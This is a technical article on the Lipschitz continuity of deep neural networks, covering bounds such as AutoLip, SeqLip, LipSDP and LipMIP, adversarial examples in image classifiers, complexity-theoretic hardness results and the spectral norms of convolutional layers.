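# Lipschitz continuity of deep neural networks, adversarial robustness and the theory of convolutional networks

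## What Lipschitz continuity means for a neural network

A function is Lipschitz continuous if its output never changes by more than some fixed number L times the change in its input. The smallest such L is the function's Lipschitz constant. For a function of one variable, it is the steepest slope that a line through two points of the graph can have or approach. The constant is 1 for sin x and 3 for 3x + 7, but x² has no constant on the whole number line because it gets steeper without limit. The condition is named after the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) recounts that he wrote down an inequality of this kind in 1864 while studying Fourier series, and later used the condition to show when a differential equation has only one solution.

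The Lipschitz constant of a neural network measures how sensitive its output is to changes in its input. If the constant is small, a slight change to the input cannot change the output much, which is why most work on the constant concerns robustness. The constant also appears in theorems on generalization, the gap between a network's error on its training data and its error on new data. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews upper limits on that gap that grow with the constant. In the theory of convolutional networks, an inequality of the same form expresses tolerance to deformation, but it uses the size of a small stretching or bending of the image instead of the distance between two inputs. In a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, one network produces samples and a second, the critic, scores samples as real or generated. The critic must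 respect a Lipschitz limit because the distance it estimates is a maximum over functions with constant at most 1 (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, 2019).

### Networks, norms and regions

A feed-forward network is a chain of simple functions. With K layers it has the form

f(x) = T_K(ρ(T_{K−1}( … ρ(T_1(x)) … ))), where T_k(z) = W_k z + b_k.

Each T_k multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W_k and adds a vector of biases b_k. Between these maps, the network applies an activation function ρ, here ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative coordinate with zero. Without it, the network would be a single linear map. In a classifier, the output f(x) contains one score for each class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Brau and colleagues point out that only the scores can be Lipschitz, because the predicted class jumps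 at a boundary, however small the step that crosses it.

A convolutional layer is a linear layer whose weights repeat many times. Its input is a stack of grids called feature maps (for a colour image, the red, green and blue values), and its i-th output map is Σ_j F_ij ∗ X_j + B_i. Here X_j is the j-th input map, F_ij is a small filter, B_i is a constant bias, and ∗ means sliding the filter over the map and taking a weighted sum at each position. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional and three fully connected layers, uses 11 × 11 pixel filters in its first layer to turn 3 maps into 96, applying the same 34,848 weights across the whole image. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, write the same operation as one very large matrix in which the filter coefficients recur across many rows. Everything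 below about weight matrices therefore also holds for convolutions, as long as W means that large matrix and not the table of filter coefficients.

To speak of "the change in the input" one needs a measure of length, a norm. The Euclidean norm ‖v‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared coordinates, and the largest-coordinate norm ‖v‖_∞ is the largest absolute value among them. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, give the definition in full generality, with one norm α for inputs, another norm β for outputs, and a region X of input space:

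L(f, X) = the supremum, over all x ≠ y in X, of ‖f(x) − f(y)‖_β / ‖x − y‖_α.

When X is the whole input space, this is the global constant. When X is smaller, such as a ball around one photograph, it is a local constant, which never exceeds the global one and is often well below it. The ReLU has global constant 1, but its local constant is 0 within distance 1 of the point −3, where it is flat. The function x² has no global constant, but its local constant on the interval from −1 to 1 is 2. Self-attention, the central layer in transformer models, is similar because it multiplies the input by itself. Luo and colleagues collect finite local bounds for it and note that no global one exists. A network of linear layers and ReLUs always has a finite global constant.

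### The constant as the largest stretch of the Jacobian

The definition compares all pairs of inputs, which is awkward to work with. Derivatives offer a way round. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, so that a tiny step v changes the output by about J(x)v. Its spectral norm ‖J(x)‖₂, the largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which it stretches any vector. In Euclidean distance, as Scaman and Virmaux state in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018),

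L(f) = the supremum over x of ‖J(x)‖₂.

L cannot be smaller than sup ‖J‖₂, because it must be at least as large as every ratio of output change to input change. For a step from x in the direction that J(x) stretches most, this ratio approaches ‖J(x)‖₂ as the step shrinks. L also cannot be larger than sup ‖J‖₂. Along the straight line from x to y, the total change in f is the sum of the changes over many small steps. Each change is at most sup ‖J‖₂ times the length of its step, and the lengths add up to ‖x − y‖₂.

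ReLU networks have kinks where no derivative exists. By Rademacher's theorem, however, a Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume, and a path that runs along a kink can be replaced by a parallel one next to it. Jordan and Dimakis extend the formula to local constants and to any pair of norms. They state it for any open region, but the region has to be convex, because the second half of the argument only works if the straight line from x to y stays inside it. Otherwise the formula can fail. For example, a function equal to 0 on one interval and 1 on a separate interval has derivative 0 throughout, but its Lipschitz constant is positive. They also warn that software can return the wrong derivative where a ReLU's input is 0. The expression 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1, but PyTorch takes the slope of the ReLU at 0 to be 0 and so returns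 a slope of 2 there.

For a ReLU network the Jacobian has an explicit form,

J(x) = W_K D_{K−1}(x) W_{K−1} … D_1(x) W_1,

where each D_k(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose input is positive at x and a 0 for the others. The network is linear on each patch of input space where this on/off pattern stays fixed, and its constant is the largest spectral norm among the patterns that actually occur. There can be exponentially many of them, and Scaman and Virmaux proved that finding the exact constant is NP-hard even with two layers.

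### Why the norm matters

The Lipschitz constant of a linear score w·x is ‖w‖₂ for Euclidean distance and ‖w‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, when distance is the largest coordinate difference. For example, if the inputs are images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and every weight is 1/28, the Euclidean length of w is 1, so the constant is 1 in Euclidean distance. The same score has constant 28 in largest-coordinate distance, because raising every pixel by ε raises the score by 784 × ε/28 = 28ε.

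*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly on purpose so that a classifier gets them wrong, to small changes adding up across many pixels. If each of the n pixels given to a linear model shifts by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the score moves by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The largest-coordinate distance remains ε however many pixels there are, while the effect on the score grows in proportion to n. The test case was a linear model separating handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

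That perturbation can be large in Euclidean distance, with a length of up to 0.25 × 28 = 7. A Euclidean guarantee therefore converts into a weak guarantee against changes limited only by the largest change to any pixel. If a classifier's answer provably holds within Euclidean distance 1 on these images, the proof covers changing all pixels at once by at most 1/28, about 0.036, and this limit shrinks as images grow. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, accordingly treat the largest-coordinate case as a separate problem, in which designs that had done well for Euclidean distance gave poor guarantees.

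### The product bound

Since the exact constant is out of reach for large networks, the usual recourse is an upper bound assembled layer by layer. Suppose g has constant L_g and f has constant L_f. Then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f ‖x − y‖,

so the composed function has constant at most L_g L_f. In a linear layer the bias cancels when one subtracts two outputs, which leaves W(x − y), and the layer's constant is the largest factor by which W stretches a vector. For Euclidean distance that is the spectral norm, and for largest-coordinate distance it is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The ReLU has constant 1 in either case, because cutting off negative values never moves two numbers further apart. Applying the rule along the whole chain gives the product bound:

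L(f) ≤ ‖W_K‖ · ‖W_{K−1}‖ · … · ‖W_1‖.

Other activations may have their own factor. Luo and colleagues list 1/4 for the sigmoid and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. The constants add when a block of layers adds its input to its output, as in residual networks, so Gouk and colleagues bound such a block by 1 plus the product of the constants of the layers inside it. They also caution that the product may not be the smallest Lipschitz constant even when every factor is exact.

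A network with two hidden units is enough to see this. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, use the absolute value, which a ReLU network can represent exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first weight matrix is the column (1, −1) and the second is the row (1, 1). Each has spectral norm √(1² + 1²) = √2, so the product bound is 2. But the network computes |x|, whose slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1.

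Moving the input from 0 to 3 shows where the factor of 2 is lost. The first layer's output moves from (0, 0) to (3, −3), a distance of 3√2, which is the full stretch of √2. The ReLU then sets the negative coordinate to zero and leaves (3, 0), of length 3. The second layer stretches by √2 only along the direction (1, 1), and it maps (3, 0) to 3, so the length doesn't change. The ReLU therefore removes one factor of √2, and the mismatch of directions removes the other. The product bound assumes that every layer reaches its worst case at once, which is impossible here.

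In the largest-coordinate norm the two matrices have norms 1 and 2, and their product is again 2. (The first matrix is also a counterexample to a remark by Huster and colleagues that the spectral norm never exceeds the largest row sum, since its spectral norm is √2 and its largest row sum is 1.) The error compounds with depth. Taking the absolute value ten times still gives |x|, with constant 1, but the product bound for the stacked network is 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

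### Adversarial examples and the layers of AlexNet

The product bound entered the study of neural networks together with adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly classified image x and a wrong label l, and looked for the perturbation r with the smallest Euclidean length that makes the classifier give x + r the label l, while keeping every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly, they used a standard gradient-based optimizer to minimize c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), where the loss is low when the network favours label l, and searched over the weight c. The loss is not convex, so the method may miss the shortest perturbation, and the distances it finds are upper bounds on the minimum. The method found an adversarial example for every sample they tried, in every network.

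Distortion here is the root-mean-square change per pixel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, two small networks with test errors of about 1.6% fell to 0% accuracy on their training images at average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065. Three linear classifiers fell to 0% at distortions between 0.062 and 0.14, and the one that required 0.14 had a test error of 20%. Multiplying by √784 = 28 converts the range from 0.058 to 0.14 into Euclidean distances of 1.6 to 3.9. Random noise is far less harmful. At a standard deviation of 0.3, about five times the smallest of these distortions, it caused only 5% errors in the network that had fallen to 0% at 0.058. Robustness to adversarial changes therefore depends on the network's sensitivity in the worst direction, which the spectral norm of the Jacobian measures. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 images was 0.006508,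 less than two grey levels out of 255, and the network classified all the altered photographs reproduced in the paper as "ostrich".

To explain this instability, Szegedy and colleagues computed the norm of each layer of AlexNet, using a formula based on the Fourier transform for the convolutional layers. The last column below multiplies their figures together, which the paper does not do.

| Layer | Norm | Product so far |
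|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 192.5 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

The result, about 793,000, is not quite a bound for the whole network because it omits the contrast-normalization layers, which rescale activations and have a constant of their own. It also relies on the paper's claim that max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, has constant 1. That claim is true when the windows do not overlap, but in AlexNet a single value can be the maximum of four overlapping windows, so each of the three pooling layers can stretch distances by up to 2. Even without these corrections, the number is too large to be useful. With pixels between 0 and 1, changing one pixel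 by one grey level is a change of length 1/255, and a constant of 793,000 would allow that change to shift the scores by about 3,100.

Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "large bounds do not automatically translate into existence of adversarial examples", whereas small bounds rule them out. One reason is that a bound can exceed the true constant. In the |x| network, it is too large by a factor of 2 at the single junction between layers. If the same happened at each of the seven junctions between AlexNet's eight layers, AlexNet's true constant would be closer to 6,200, and the table would not show it. The true constant is also a worst case over all possible inputs, most of which look like static, and the local constant around a photograph may be much lower. The evidence that AlexNet is fragile comes from the perturbed images, and the layer norms are only consistent with it.

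The other half of their statement also needs a qualification, because a bound is usefully small only if it is small relative to the margin, which is the score of the top class minus the score of the runner-up. Dividing the weights and biases of AlexNet's last layer by 793,000 reduces the product to 1, but every image is still classified as before, including the adversarial images classified as ostriches, because all the scores, and therefore the margins, shrink by the same factor.

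## Bounding the Lipschitz constant of a trained network

As the |x| network showed, the product bound is too large when the output of one layer does not point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer stretches some direction by its full spectral norm and sends it to the unit vector u, while the next layer stretches the unit vector v most. Only the part of u that survives the activation and lies along v gets the full second stretch. If each matrix has one singular value far larger than the rest, the junction between the two layers multiplies the bound by about

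max over σ of |σ_1 u_1 v_1 + … + σ_n u_n v_n|,

where σ_i, between 0 and 1, is the slope of the activation at unit i. The maximum comes from switching on only the units where u_i v_i is positive, or only those where it is negative. It equals 1 only when u and v lie along the same line.

Scaman and Virmaux calculated this factor for random directions. In a wide layer, the coordinates of a random unit vector behave like independent Gaussian numbers divided by √n, so the positive products add up to about ½ · E|U| · E|V|, where U and V are standard Gaussians and E denotes the average. Since E|U| = E|V| = √(2/π), the factor is 1/π, or about 0.32. A network with K linear layers has K − 1 junctions, so the product bound would be too large by a factor of π^(K−1), which is about 100 for five layers. This is an idealized best case for improving the bound. In trained networks, the directions are not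 independent, and the second singular value is often not small.

For the |x| network, u = (1, −1)/√2 and v = (1, 1)/√2. Their entrywise products are ½ and −½, so the junction contributes a factor of ½, which accounts for the entire error in the network's product bound.

### AutoLip, SeqLip and slopes that never occur together

Scaman and Virmaux turned this observation into an algorithm. They replaced the on/off patterns in the Jacobian formula, which depend on the input, with every conceivable combination of slopes:

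L(f) ≤ max over all σ_k with entries in [0, 1] of ‖W_K diag(σ_{K−1}) W_{K−1} … diag(σ_1) W_1‖₂.

For |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the expression inside the norm is σ_1 − σ_2, whose largest absolute value is 1, so the bound is exact. For the identity function, written as x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the expression is σ_1 + σ_2, whose maximum is 2. The true constant is 1, but the maximization includes the pattern (1, 1), which no interval of inputs produces because one unit is off whenever the other is on.

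The method cannot do better here because its formula does not include the biases. Its bound must hold for every choice of them. If the second unit receives δ − x instead of −x, for a small positive δ, both units are on between 0 and δ, and the slope there is 2. An arbitrarily small change to a bias can therefore raise the exact constant from 1 to 2, so any valid bound that uses only the weight matrices must be at least 2.

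Searching all combinations of slopes is impractical for a deep network. SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's algorithm for chains of layers, splits the problem into one maximization per junction. It factors each matrix into its singular values and directions, assigns the square roots of a middle layer's singular values to the junctions on either side, and multiplies the maxima found at the junctions. Brute force can try every on/off pattern at a junction with up to 20 units. For wider layers, a greedy version searches for the maximum by gradient ascent. Its results were within 1% of the exact optimum in every case Scaman and Virmaux could check, but the ascent can stop before the maximum and return too small a number, so its result is not a proven upper bound.

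Their other algorithm, AutoLip, extends the product bound to any program made of differentiable steps. It goes through the steps in order, assigning each the constant L_k = Σ_i (largest size of the derivative with respect to input i) × L_i. This gives the product bound for a plain chain of layers and adds the constants of branches that meet in a sum. For example, for ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x| with ω positive, the two terms get constants ½ and ½ + ω, and their total, 1 + ω, is exact. For a linear layer, including a convolution, AutoLip finds the spectral norm by repeated multiplication, using automatic differentiation instead of writing out the matrix.

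Scaman and Virmaux trained networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer on 15,000 synthetic points. With only two inputs, a grid search over the plane closely approximates the true Lipschitz constant from below.

| Layers | AutoLip | SeqLip | Steepest slope at the data points | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 5.4 | 6.5 |
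| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 10.0 | 17.1 |

AutoLip's bound is 5 times too high at four layers and more than 1,100 times too high at ten. SeqLip's is still about 144 times too high at ten layers. On AlexNet, AutoLip gave a bound of 3.62 × 10⁷, and the greedy version of SeqLip, restricted to the 200 largest singular values of each layer, gave 5.45 × 10⁶. (Szegedy and colleagues' layer norms came from different weights, so their product differs.) SeqLip's improvement on AlexNet was a factor of 6.6, or about 1.3 for each of the network's seven junctions. A factor of 1/π at every junction would have improved the bound about 3,000-fold. Misaligned directions account for part of the looseness, but these figures don't show how far SeqLip's bound is from AlexNet's true constant.

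### LipSDP and its first version

LipSDP considers all the junctions together. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced it in 2019, and Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, restate its main theorem. Take two inputs that differ by Δx. For hidden unit i, write Δv_i for the change in the number that enters the activation and Δφ_i for the change in the number that leaves it. A ReLU never reverses a change or enlarges it, so Δφ_i lies between 0 and Δv_i, which means

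Δφ_i (Δv_i − Δφ_i) ≥ 0.

Now look for a number L and non-negative weights λ_i such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² ≥ Σ_i 2λ_i Δφ_i (Δv_i − Δφ_i)

for all values of Δx and the Δφ_i, treated as free variables. In the actual network the right side is never negative, so neither is the left, and L is a valid bound. Both sides are quadratic, so the requirement is that a certain symmetric matrix have no negative eigenvalue. The entries of that matrix depend linearly on L² and the weights. Finding the smallest L² is therefore a semidefinite program, a kind of convex optimization problem for which standard solvers exist.

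In the |x| network, let the input change by d and the outputs of the two hidden units by p and q. With L = 1 and both weights equal to 1, the left side minus the right side is

d² − (p + q)² − 2p(d − p) − 2q(−d − q) = (d − p + q)²,

which is never negative, so LipSDP proves the exact constant. For the identity network it gives 2, for the reason already given: the condition contains no biases.

Fazlyab and colleagues' tightest version also linked pairs of units. It assumed that the difference between two units' changes obeys the same rule as a single unit's change:

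(Δφ_1 − Δφ_2)(Δv_1 − Δv_2 − Δφ_1 + Δφ_2) ≥ 0.

Pauli and colleagues showed with a counterexample in 2021 that this is false. The error appears even in a function as simple as f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. The inputs to the two hidden units differ only by a constant, so Δv_1 = Δv_2, and the assumed rule becomes −(Δφ_1 − Δφ_2)² ≥ 0. This would mean that the output never changes. The semidefinite program therefore gives a Lipschitz bound of 0, although the function's Lipschitz constant is 1.

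Two versions without these links remain valid. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight λ_i for each hidden unit, and LipSDP-Layer has one for each layer, so it needs less computation but gives a looser bound. In Xu and Sivaranjani's comparison of 13 algorithms on small random networks, LipSDP-Neuron was among the tightest methods but also among the slowest, because a single matrix includes every layer. On networks of 30 layers or more, neither version finished within the one-hour limit. Cutting the network into blocks of 10 layers and multiplying the blocks' bounds makes the computation feasible, but brings back the product bound's error at each cut.

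### Bounds for a small region

ECLipsE-Gen-Local, Xu and Sivaranjani's method, replaces the large program with a sequence of small ones, one per layer. Each step passes on a matrix that summarizes the constraints from the earlier layers, so the computation grows linearly with depth. The method bounds the Lipschitz constant only within a ball around one input. Before processing a layer's activations, it bounds how far each unit's input can move within the ball. A unit's slope is exactly 1 if its input stays positive and exactly 0 if its input stays negative, so only the remaining units need the full range of slopes.

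This solves the problem with the identity network everywhere except near zero. For inputs between 2 and 4, the unit that receives x is always on and the unit that receives −x is always off, so the local bound is 1. The biases do affect this bound, because they help determine which units can switch.

The method has three variants. Acc chooses a separate weight for each unit and gives the tightest bounds, Fast uses one weight per layer, and CF replaces the optimization with a formula and takes almost no time. Xu and Sivaranjani tested them on random fully connected networks with up to 70 layers, up to 120 units per layer, and five inputs in a ball of radius 1. At 40 layers of 100 units, Acc's bound was more than 10⁷ times smaller than that of LipSDP-Neuron cut into blocks. Part of that difference arises because Acc bounds the local constant, while LipSDP bounds the global one. The largest gaps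 occurred where the network was nearly flat inside the ball.

Local bounds can become much tighter as the ball shrinks. For a random network of 30 layers with 128 units each, the product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the norm of the Jacobian at the centre of the ball, a lower bound on the local constant, was 0.0015. Acc's bound dropped sharply at radius 1/25 and Fast's at 1/125, and both approached 0.0015 as the ball shrank further. Gains were smaller for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained with a penalty on its derivatives. Its product bound was 236, and using local bounds from Fast instead increased the average distance within which its answer provably holds by a factor of 6.14.

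### Exact values and sampled estimates

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computes the local constant exactly, for ReLU networks with a single output and for inputs measured by the largest coordinate change or by the sum of absolute changes. It writes the Jacobian formula as a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be 0 or 1. Each ReLU gets a variable a that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. The difficulty is that the gradient contains products a·y, where y is itself a variable. If y is known to lie between −B and B, however, a new variable g equals a·y exactly when

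−Ba ≤ g ≤ Ba and y − B(1 − a) ≤ g ≤ y + B(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces g = 0, and setting a = 1 forces g = y. Jordan and Dimakis compute such limits for every unit from the limits on the input region, then pass the program to a standard solver.

The solver's answer is exact if the network is in what Jordan and Dimakis call general position, which rules out coincidences such as two units in a one-input network switching at the same point. The identity network violates this condition because both of its units switch at x = 0, where the constraints allow both to count as on, so the program could return 2. Jordan and Dimakis prove that networks that violate the condition occupy zero volume in parameter space. The worst-case running time is exponential, although solvers often do much better. Stopping a solver early still gives a valid upper bound. Jordan and Dimakis do not expect LipMIP to scale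 to large image classifiers, but they value it as a reference for measuring the error of other methods.

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, handles large classifiers by estimating the local Lipschitz constant instead of computing a guaranteed bound. It draws random points from a ball around an input, computes the gradient of the difference between two class scores at each point, and records the largest gradient norm in each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these batch maxima and uses the estimated upper end of the distribution as the constant.

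A steep region that none of the samples hits does not affect the fit. In 784 dimensions, a ball of half the radius has 2⁻⁷⁸⁴ of the volume, so uniform samples from a ball around an MNIST image will practically never land in a given ball of half the radius inside it. An adversary who follows the gradient may still get there. An estimate that is too low is dangerous because it overstates the network's robustness. Sampling can miss much steeper slopes even with two inputs. In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network, the steepest slope at the data points was 10.0, but the grid search found 17.1.

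Still, 10.0 is far closer to 17.1 than AutoLip's 19,248 is. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (Khromov and Singh, 2024) compared simple lower and upper bounds across many architectures and data sets. It also found that the lower bound, the largest gradient found on data, tracked the true constant much better than the product bound did. Both bounds showed double descent as networks got wider, peaking and then falling. A large product bound is thus weak evidence that a trained network has a large Lipschitz constant, though finding only small gradients on sampled data doesn't prove that the constant is small.

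| Method | Result | Main cost | Size of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoLip | Global upper bound, often very loose | One norm per layer | AlexNet |
| SeqLip, greedy version | Estimate of a global upper bound, 1.5 to 8 times below AutoLip in tests | One maximization per junction | AlexNet, with 200 singular values per layer |
| LipSDP | Global upper bound, among the tightest | One large semidefinite program | Over an hour at 30 or more layers unless cut into blocks |
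| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Local upper bound, nearly exact in very small balls | Linear in depth | 70 fully connected layers |
| LipMIP | Exact local constant, in two norms other than the Euclidean | Exponential in the worst case | Small networks |
| CLEVER | Local estimate without a guarantee | Gradients at sampled points | Large image classifiers |

### What is provably hard

Complexity theory helps explain why no method in the table is exact, fast and applicable to every network. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, an assumption written P ≠ NP.

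Scaman and Virmaux's proof for two layers comes down to a simple family of networks,

f(x) = ReLU(w_1·x) + … + ReLU(w_n·x),

where the vectors w_i are linearly independent. Every on/off pattern then occurs for some x, and the gradient is the sum of the vectors whose units are on. The Lipschitz constant is therefore the length of the longest sum that one can make from a subset of n given vectors. There are 2ⁿ subsets, and finding the best one is NP-hard.

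That leaves open whether one could approximate the constant efficiently. Jordan and Dimakis showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can do so for the two norms that LipMIP uses with a guaranteed approximation ratio that grows slightly more slowly than the size of the network. ETH is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which involves at most three variables. ETH states that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case.

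ETH is false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), times a polynomial factor. Anthropic's *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation that an internal Claude model found on 16 October. Both results come with machine-checked Lean proofs. Jordan and Dimakis's theorem, as stated, assumes ETH, so its premise is now known to be false.

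Its conclusion still holds under P ≠ NP, and in a stronger form. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes Jordan and Dimakis's result as NP-hardness and shows that, for three-layer ReLU networks, it is also NP-hard to approximate the Lipschitz constant within any multiplicative factor. This holds for every ℓp norm, including the Euclidean and largest-coordinate norms. The proof starts from the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a two-layer network has a positive output for some input. Passing that output through one more ReLU gives a three-layer network whose Lipschitz constant is 0 if the original output is never positive, and greater than 0 otherwise. An algorithm that always approximated the constant within some fixed factor, however large, could distinguish these two cases and so solve the original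 problem.

For two layers, Froese and colleagues prove that exact computation is NP-hard in all these norms, which extends Scaman and Virmaux's Euclidean result. They start with a graph whose nodes have k colours and search for a clique, a set of k mutually connected nodes, with one node of each colour. They translate this search into a network with k + 1 inputs. With T = k + k(k − 1)/2, the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² if such a clique exists and at most 8T² − 8 if it does not (288 and 280 for k = 3). Because this gap is so narrow, the construction proves hardness only for exact or very precise computation, unlike the three-layer argument.

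The refutation of ETH does remove the support for a set of lower bounds on running time. A network with d inputs and ℓ layers of at most n units has on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear patches, and listing them all gives its Lipschitz constant. With five inputs and 100 units per hidden layer, that means about 10¹⁰ patches for two layers and 10²⁰ for three. Froese and colleagues concluded that listing is essentially optimal. They argued that, for a fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in any algorithm's running time must grow at least in proportion to d, even if the running time may also include a factor that depends only on d. Their paper is dated September 2026, less than two months before the refutation, which invalidates the step of their proof that used ETH to rule out a correspondingly fast search for cliques.

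Fortnow points out on Computational Complexity that the failure of ETH does not make its consequences false, so a lower bound without a proof may still be true. The new algorithm also does not speed up NP problems in general, because translating a problem such as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT can increase the number of variables too much. It does not change what a computer can do today either, since Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version of OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

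Froese and colleagues also show that the problem is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, d. This is evidence against any algorithm whose running time is a function of d times a fixed-degree polynomial in the network's size. The hardness proof does not use ETH, but ruling out such algorithms requires the assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. ETH would have implied this assumption, and the refutation of ETH leaves open whether it holds. P ≠ NP is not known to imply it.

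All these results concern the worst network of a given size, and some restricted classes are easier. If every weight after the first layer is non-negative, the network computes a convex function. Froese and colleagues show that its constant can then be found in polynomial time when an input change is measured by the sum of its absolute coordinate changes, and in 2^d times polynomial time when it is measured by the largest one. The theorems rule out only a polynomial-time method that guarantees a good approximation for every network. A tight bound is still possible for a particular trained network, or for a small ball around one of its inputs, as ECLipsE-Gen-Local's results illustrate.

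## The Lipschitz constant of a convolutional layer

Most of the bounds above start from the spectral norm of each layer's matrix, but a convolutional layer's matrix is usually too big to write down. *Fantastic Four* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of a layer with 64 filters of 7 × 7 pixels, applied to a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The filters move two pixels at a time, so the matrix measures 802,816 × 150,528. Each of its about 121 billion entries is either zero or a copy of one of 9,408 weights.

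### Splitting a convolution by frequency

This repetition makes the singular values easy to find if the image wraps around, so that a filter running off the right edge continues at the left. Such wrapping is known as circular padding. Take a circle of n pixels and a kernel K, the list of filter coefficients. The output at position j is Σ_p K_p x_{j+p}, a weighted sum of shifted copies of the input. Now let the input be a wave, x_j = e^{iθj}, with θ a multiple of 2π/n so that the wave fits the circle. Shifting it by p pixels only multiplies it by e^{iθp}, so the output is the same wave multiplied by

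K̂(θ) = Σ_p K_p e^{iθp}.

The n waves are orthogonal and every input is a combination of them, so the numbers |K̂(θ)| are the singular values of the convolution. The largest of these is the convolution's Lipschitz constant.

The kernel [1, −1] computes x_j − x_{j+1} and scales a wave of frequency θ by |1 − e^{iθ}| = 2|sin(θ/2)|. A constant input has θ = 0 and becomes zero. The factor is largest at θ = π, where it equals 2 and the input 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 2, −2, 2, −2. The layer's constant is therefore 2 when n is even. When n is odd, the signs cannot alternate all the way around the circle, so the constant is less than 2, for example √3 for n = 3.

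In an image, each wave has a horizontal and a vertical frequency, and each pair of input and output channels has its own K̂. At each of the n² frequencies, the values of K̂ form a small matrix with one row per output channel and one column per input channel. In *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2018), Sedghi, Gupta and Long proved that the layer's singular values are those of all the small matrices taken together. Their algorithm takes two lines of code, one to compute the Fourier transform of the kernel and one to compute the singular values of the small matrices. With m input and m output channels, its running time grows as n²m²(m + log n), compared with n⁶m³ for the full matrix. For 64 channels of 32 × 32 pixels, this makes it roughly a million times faster. The Fourier formula that Szegedy and colleagues used for AlexNet in 2013 was already a maximum over frequencies.

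### Why the reshaped kernel gives too small a norm

Spectral normalization divides a layer's weights by their spectral norm to make the layer's Lipschitz constant 1. Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues introduced the method in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018). For convolutions, they reshaped the filter coefficients into a small matrix T instead of using the large matrix. T has one row per output channel and c_in·h·w columns, where c_in is the number of input channels and the filters are h pixels high and w pixels wide. For the kernel [1, −1], T is a single row with norm √2, but the layer's constant is 2. Dividing the kernel by √2 therefore leaves a layer with constant 2/√2 = √2, greater than 1.

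T describes what the layer does to one patch of the image, but patches overlap. In the alternating input, every pixel contributes to two outputs. In general, a pixel lies in at most hw patches, so the squared lengths of all patches add up to at most hw times the squared length of the image. This gives the correction factor √(hw):

‖T‖₂ ≤ norm of the layer ≤ √(hw) · ‖T‖₂.

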